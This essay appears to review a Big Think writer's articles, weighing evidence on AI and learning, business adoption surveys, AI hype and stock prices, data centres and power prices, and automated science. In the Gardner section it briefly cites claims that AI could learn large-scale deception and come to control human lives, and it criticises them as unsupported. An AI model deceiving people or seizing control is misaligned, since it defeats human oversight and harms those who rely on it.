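The first trial probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could reach three by asking the assistant. In the second trial everyone took an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

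How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% right afterwards. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as the comparison group.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly assigned who could use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0%, and they wrote better essays without help. The gains lasted among students who had used AI to explain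 things, but faded among the few who had mostly let it write for them.

Different incentives may explain the two results. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of performance, so they had little reason to do more than copy the answer. The undergraduates knew that they would be tested and that their performance affected their pay. AI probably does the most damage to learning when people have no reason to learn, as is the case with a fair amount of homework.

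Other trials have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In a trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved users' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

Like Gerlich's study, studies that let people decide whether to use AI have trouble separating its effects from existing differences between users and non-users. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but those who asked may have been slower to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing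 practice were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to elite contest teams.

The experiments support Gerlich's advice better than they support the survey's headline finding. People tend to learn less from a task when AI does it for them, and may learn more when AI explains it. This is uncertain because participants in both of the large trials chose how to use the assistant.

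Nobody knows yet whether years of AI use erode an ability that people already have, so the question in Pomeroy's headline remains unanswered. The two large trials followed people for a week at most and mainly tested fractions, reading and factual knowledge. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) calls the effect on critical thinking at work "an open empirical question", and *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that few studies compare everyday AI habits with an objective test of unaided reasoning.

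### Phones in schools

Shortly before the article on critical thinking, Pomeroy wrote a column about the push to ban smartphones in schools. According to Big Think's summary, the "anti-phone fervor" in many ways "mirrors moral panics of the past", when public alarm was out of proportion to the threat.

The same comparison can be made for AI. Frankel's feature opens with Socrates, who reportedly feared that writing would destroy memory. Past false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence for the next one, but they can't prove it false. If they count against the worry about phones, they should also count against the worry about chatbots. And if a single survey of self-reported habits is enough to raise concern about AI, similar surveys about phones deserve consideration too.

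Pomeroy seems to have been more sceptical about phones than about AI, although there is little difference in the evidence to justify this. One could defend the distinction because a phone mostly distracts pupils from their work, whereas a chatbot can do the work for them, but phones also take over mental work. Gong and Yang found that the Google effect is more likely when people browse on a phone than on a computer.

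### Howard Gardner and who owns intelligence

In 2026 Pomeroy wrote about what counts as intelligence in *Who owns intelligence?*, a Big Think profile based on an interview with the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner. Gardner's 1983 book *Frames of Mind* argued that people have several distinct intelligences (now eight) and that IQ tests capture too little of the mind. Pomeroy reports that some psychologists call the theory pseudoscience and that Gardner admits it is hard to test, but his tone is friendly.

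Gardner expects AI to handle much of the standard curriculum, so schools can focus on making pupils good citizens and workers rather than clever or knowledgeable. This fits poorly with the earlier article, because citizens who learn from AI will still need to judge what it tells them, a problem Pomeroy doesn't raise.

In a new preface to the book, Gardner argues that it is now up to sceptics to show that large language models don't understand. Gardner credits the models with at least four of the eight intelligences: musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic and naturalistic. Oddly, the list leaves out the linguistic and logical kinds, at which language models are strongest, perhaps because Gardner took them for granted. It also includes bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, which Pomeroy defines as expertise in using one's body. A language model can describe a dance step but has no body to perform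 it with, and Pomeroy does not challenge Gardner's claim.

Near the end, Pomeroy writes in his own voice that there "may soon come a time when artificial intelligence essentially controls our lives" and pictures humans "dethroned as masters of Earth". He gives no evidence for this, and nothing he quotes from Gardner goes that far. In his 2024 article on deception, he at least made the loss of control depend on AI learning to deceive on a large scale.

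## AI hype, business use, electricity and automated science

Pomeroy was more measured in an article on how much businesses use AI. Big Think published "AI adoption rates look weak — but the data hides a bigger story" in October 2025, and Johnson (2025), the magazine's managing editor, recommended it to newsletter readers that week. Many investors were asking whether AI was a bubble. Pomeroy thought that question too simple and answered three narrower ones:

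- Are some AI startups and their suppliers overvalued relative to their current finances? There is a strong case that they are.
- Has the hype about AGI or rapid job losses run ahead of the technology? Probably.
- Will AI fizzle out? "Undeniably" not.

The most useful thing the article does is separate these questions, because share prices can collapse while a technology spreads. Two months later, the blog Conversable Economist (2025) made the same point with a saying that the 1990s dot-com boom in shares was a bubble but the internet was not. All three answers are Pomeroy's own. He argues for the third at length, but gives no share prices or earnings to support the first and very little to support the second.

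### The case that AI will last

Most of the company figures in the article look bad for AI. QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in June 2025 that about eight in ten companies used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and that about as many saw no significant effect on profits. Two months later, researchers at MIT's NANDA project reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". They had analysed 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Johnson's newsletter described the 95% as the share of AI rollouts "that fail", which overstates the finding, because a tool can save people time before it affects a company's accounts.

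Pomeroy also wrote, citing the US Census Bureau, that companies of all sizes had reduced their use of AI since June. This overstates the decline. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI fell from about 14% to 12% that summer, according to a chart in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, but the smallest firms kept increasing their use. Goldschlag, of the US-based Economic Innovation Group, puts the rate for all firms at 10% in September 2025, up from 4.6% at the start of 2024.

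Pomeroy's first reason for looking past the company figures is that individuals had taken up AI on their own. He cites three economists, named by Brookings as Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, and that 23% of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week. It had spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer did, though Pomeroy fairly adds that computers cost more and were harder to set up. The MIT team found a "shadow AI economy" in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, but workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work.

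These figures show that personal use was common. They don't show the "surge" in the article's subtitle, because the economists' data came from before the 2025 plateau and the MIT figure has no earlier one to compare it with. A Stanford survey found that use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, according to Workplace Insight's *AI adoption slows in workplaces despite hype and massive investment*. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November 2026, cites two other surveys that show use at work still rising towards 50%.

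His second reason is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only replying. Here he relies mostly on forecasts. Alexander Sukharevsky, who leads QuantumBlack, told Pomeroy to think of agents as "an infinite army of interns" that people must organise and supply with the right information. Pomeroy discloses that QuantumBlack offers companies prebuilt agents, so Sukharevsky has a commercial reason for optimism. The MIT team expected several companies to commit to AI suppliers within a few quarters, and a consulting firm reported that 55% of its clients planned to spend money on reorganising, almost entirely because of AI. None of this measures how many firms were using agents. Pomeroy writes that agents were "in the early stages of implementation", so the subtitle, which an editor may have written, is stronger than his own account.

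### Why adoption surveys disagree

Part of the gap between companies' and workers' answers comes from how the questions were worded. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares this with a European survey in which firms report whether they use any of eight AI technologies for any purpose. Of the EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025. The economists applied the European pattern to estimate that 34% used it for some purpose, close to the 35–40%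 of workers who said they used it on the job.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question to "any of its business functions", and the US rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. Firms can't have adopted AI that quickly, so nearly all of the jump must come from the new wording. But the European pattern predicts a much larger rise, to about 45%. The economists suspect that a list of specific technologies picks up uses that a general question misses. They call the gap between firms and workers "mostly illusory", which seems too strong when the new wording produced only a fifth of the predicted rise.

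Surveys also differ in how they count. For example, nine companies might have 10 employees each and not use AI, while a tenth has 910 employees, 400 of whom use it. The adoption rate is 10% if every company counts equally, 91% if companies are weighted by staff, and 40% if workers are counted instead. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve note that found the same pattern at the end of 2025, when the adoption rate was 18% of firms, 78% of firms weighted by staff, and 41% of workers.

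The 2026 figures differ just as widely. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Census rate for all firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares surveys with payment records. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

| Who was counted | What counted as adoption | Date | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
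| US firms of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | The same | October 2026 | About 40% | Willison |
| US businesses in the payment firm Ramp's data | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
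| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

McKinsey's rate is the highest partly because its respondents tend to work for large organisations. More than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Pomeroy cited McKinsey's "8 in 10" and the Census decline a few paragraphs apart without saying that they measure different things, which makes them look more contradictory than they are.

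### The three answers a year later

Pomeroy had said that the McKinsey and MIT analysts would regard the dip in adoption as temporary, and adoption did rise again. The Census rate for all firms rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and the rate for large firms rose from about 30% to about 40% between February and October. The trend may become harder to follow because the Census Bureau changed its question again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called AI.

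Businesses have adopted AI faster than it has changed them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. Tabarrok (2026) noted in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of firms in a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26 reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These results so far support Pomeroy's doubts about rapid job losses.

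His doubts about AGI have held up less well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium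 Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

This conclusion suits Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but the missed forecasts are easy to check. They don't strictly refute Pomeroy, who was comparing the hype with the technology of October 2025, when AGI did not exist. Still, a reader who took "probably" as a reason to discount the companies' predictions would have ended up further from the truth than one who believed them and allowed for a delay. Todd agrees with Pomeroy about the economy, where most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

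Pomeroy's answer about overvalued companies looked right in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. By 20 November the index was down for the year. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% that day, just after its stock market debut, according to Troise and Veiga's *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (2026).

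New limits on construction would hurt even a fairly priced company, so a fall in price doesn't prove that shares were overvalued. The Nasdaq also hit its record a year after Pomeroy's article, so his answer was little help in predicting when prices would fall.

He was right that AI would not fizzle out. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd found they had reached $100 billion by July.

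Pomeroy ended the article with a guess about timing. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution took eight decades, and that even if AI's transformation goes four times faster, "we still have a long ride to go". That would be 20 years, but he doesn't explain why he chose four. Goldschlag's examples make slow change plausible. For instance, the share of employed American adults who used a computer at work took 13 years to rise from 25% to 50%.

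### Data centres, power bills and the grid

The voters were hostile to data centres partly because of power bills. Pomeroy has written two articles suggesting that AI could help the electricity system as well as burden it.

In the first, a 2024 piece for Freethink that Big Think also lists, he asked whether the grid of the future can run without AI. In an excerpt in Switchgear Magazine, he credits "many scientists and grid experts" with the view that machine learning is exactly what a grid powered by renewables needs. Operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, which gets harder as wind, solar panels and home batteries replace a few large power plants. Gordon van Welie, of New England's grid operator, said in the Salata Institute's *Using AI to unlock the grid* that the system is growing from a few hundred generators to millions of devices, and that he expected AI to be "fundamental"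 to managing it. That is a good argument that AI will be useful, but it doesn't show that a grid couldn't run without it. AI also won't relieve the strain soon. The World Economic Forum (2026) called the idea that AI will make power systems more efficient a comforting thought, but said waiting for this is "futile today".

The second article, "Why AI data centers might lower electricity prices — not raise them", appeared in *The Energy Transition*, the April 2026 issue of Big Think's magazine. Its argument depends on fixed costs. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 billion and the utility needs no new equipment, that falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year to serve the data centre, it rises to 11.7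 cents, unless the data centre pays the difference.

American utilities have spare capacity that could help keep electricity costs down. They build for the hours of highest demand and on average use only 53% of their peak capacity, according to a Duke University analysis that Pomeroy cites. Data centres draw power steadily around the clock, so they can use some of that spare capacity. They can also switch to batteries when other demand is high. In a study described by MIT Sloan, this kind of flexibility cut costs by between 2% and 7%.

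Pomeroy's most striking example is Virginia, where data centres use 26% of the electricity but households pay 9% less for power than the national average. The example is weak evidence because companies may build data centres where power is already cheap. Price changes over time are a better test, and researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that inflation-adjusted prices fell over five years in the states where demand grew most. Pomeroy also quotes their warning that growth can raise prices where supply is tight, "as is currently the case in many states".

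His main interviewee, Ian Magruder, runs Utilize, a coalition that campaigns for better use of the grid and whose backers include Google. Magruder told Big Think that pushing more power through the existing grid would put "significant downward pressure" on prices. Pomeroy himself claims only that data centres can lower costs if governments adopt wise policies and operators use smart technology. He says the residents of Joliet, Illinois, who packed a meeting to oppose a $20 billion data centre, were right to be concerned. The city approved the project that month anyway, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 04.07.2026* (2026).

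Later evidence supports both the argument and its conditions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a study that again found that data centres lowered prices by spreading fixed costs, but warned that this might not continue. Heatmap reported that bills had risen 21% in New Jersey and 25% in Washington, D.C., both in a regional market where demand is outstripping supply. Virginia, Pomeroy's best example, is in the same market, so its electricity may not stay cheap.

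### An AI scientist

In 2024 Pomeroy interviewed Sam Rodriques, co-founder of the nonprofit FutureHouse, for Freethink's *Can we automate science?* Rodriques said it was possible to build AI scientists "better than we are". The evidence was PaperQA2, an agent that searches and reads scientific papers until it can answer a question. PhD students and postdocs found fewer errors in its articles than in Wikipedia's on the same topics. That is impressive, but reviewing papers is only one part of science, and a Wikipedia article is easier to beat than an expert's review.

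Rodriques said each of FutureHouse's robots could do only one thing, and he thought robots were very far from being able to inject a mouse in the tail vein. He expected "really high-quality discoveries" from AI within two or three years and Nobel-worthy ones by 2050.

In his introduction, Pomeroy called AI's stories, songs and art "mere parlor tricks" compared with automating discovery and wrote that an AI scientist would almost certainly win a Nobel Prize if it worked. He was more sceptical in his questions, asking whether a language model could ever have a truly new idea, such as the steam engine, and why a system trained on its own output would not descend into nonsense. Rodriques answered that a model could generate 100,000 ideas and pick out the good one, and that experiments would correct its mistakes.

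FutureHouse has since moved beyond literature reviews. In 2025 it combined its agents into a system called Robin, which it says automates the key intellectual steps of research. MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* describes how a FutureHouse scientist used the agents to identify a gene that may be linked to polycystic ovary syndrome. According to IntuitionLabs, the systems are now part of Edison Scientific's platform.

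By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which was the clearest answer to Pomeroy's question about new ideas. Rodriques had named biology and machine learning as the most likely fields for a prize-winning discovery, but mathematicians can check a proof without the laboratory experiments that biologists need.
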